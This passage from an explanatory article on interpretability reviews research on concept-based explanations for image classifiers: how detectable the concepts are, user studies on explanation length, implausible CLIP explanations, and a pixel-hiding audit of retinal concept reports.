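If a network cannot recognise bathtubs, it can hardly use them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well concepts can be recognised by training simple linear models to detect them from a network's activations. They measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class was, where 100% is perfect. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe dataset, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use them to explain. In a bird dataset, the medians were 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and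 colours, and 65.9% for species.

A method called IBD was used to explain ten scene classes, and each explanation included at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five top concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

This comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained on them directly. A network might also use part of a concept, such as the white curve of a bathtub's rim, without being able to detect bathtubs in general, but "bathtub" would then be a misleading name for what it uses.

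Some of the explanations Canizales and colleagues found are implausible. One of the five most common explanations for CLIP's correct recognition of ships was the set "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". For fields of annual crops, "fairy" alone was enough to preserve the prediction in many images. The researchers suggest that irrelevant concepts can reveal faulty reasoning in a classifier, but they note that VGG19's larger share of irrelevant concepts may come from the poor translation between its activations and CLIP's.

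An analyst who sees "sausage" therefore can't easily tell whether the classifier is using something strange or the explanation is wrong, and the same is true of one who sees a bright patch on a background. A more direct test would be to add sausages to pictures of ships, or to look for long, rounded shapes in the pictures concerned.

### How many concepts can people handle?

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify which concepts were present in images. A formula then combined their answers with the importance of each concept to predict which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. They used only images for which the formula gave the right answer with correct concept labels, so participants who identified every concept correctly would have produced the right prediction every time. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

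| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Classifier's output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Concepts were barely more useful than examples and took longer. More concepts made people slower without improving the predictions. Given a choice of explanation lengths, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Most participants had little machine learning experience, and developers might accept longer explanations.

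Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts per explanation. The vocabulary can still be larger, because each explanation may use only one or two of its concepts.

CRAFT helped people more with the huskies and wolves, perhaps because they could learn from pictures of each concept instead of having to check off a list of words.

### Auditing concepts by hiding pixels

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes testing concept explanations with a version of LIME that predicts changes in each concept's strength instead of the class score. It replaces LIME's linear model with boosted decision trees, because the effect of hiding two regions together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

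The method was tested on 40 photographs of the retina, where the concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the point where the optic nerve enters the eye). The concepts came either from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, or from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about each image. Neither system was classifying diseases, so the audit could test whether a reported concept depended on the right part of the image, but not whether a diagnosis depended on the concept.

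The results varied greatly by concept. For Qwen2.5-VL, the correlation between how much of the relevant area was hidden and how much the reported concept changed ranged across datasets from 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels and from 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. MedSAM's correlation, by contrast, was highest for lesions in three of the four datasets.

Mollapour and colleagues also added an irrelevant NHS logo to the photographs and measured how much the new explanations overlapped with the original ones, with 1 meaning no change. For MedSAM's optic disc, the overlap was at least 0.91 in three datasets but only 0.45 in the fourth. For MedSAM's blood vessels, it was between 0.25 and 0.43. A doctor would see the same word, "vessels", in both explanations and might not notice that the evidence behind it had changed.

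The audit has some of the faults it tests for. It hides regions by blacking them out, which Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge can create artificial patterns. The software divided each retina into only about seven superpixels, too few to isolate a small lesion. The audit also used 50 altered images per photograph. Seven regions have only 128 possible combinations, so testing them all would have removed the sampling noise with about two and a half times as many images.

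### Where concepts have an advantage

Concepts are most useful for questions about groups of images. Canizales and colleagues randomly split each group of similar predictions or mistakes in half and found that, in most cases, the most common explanations in the two halves largely agreed. When they mixed several groups, each explanation applied to a much smaller share of the images, which suggests that the explanations were specific to each group.

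This agreement shows that the results are repeatable when the vocabulary and erasure method are fixed. But the two halves would also agree if the "sausage" vector were wrong in the same way for both.

A concept explanation can also name a suspected shortcut, whereas people have to work out for themselves what the marked pixels in a map mean. This may be why people in Adebayo and colleagues' study rejected the faulty dog classifier when they were shown concepts and a warning, but not when they were shown maps.

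### Location and access

CRAFT and ConEx need attribution maps to locate their concepts, so they have some of the same problems as those maps. Concept maps from late layers are also coarse, because each position in a late layer covers a large part of the image. Hiding one line at a time is a more direct way to find out, for example, which line of a scanned invoice mattered.

Perturbation methods still have an advantage for outside auditors who can only submit images, but they have practical limits. Mollapour and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their audit because submitting so many altered retinal images appeared to trigger Google's safety or usage restrictions.
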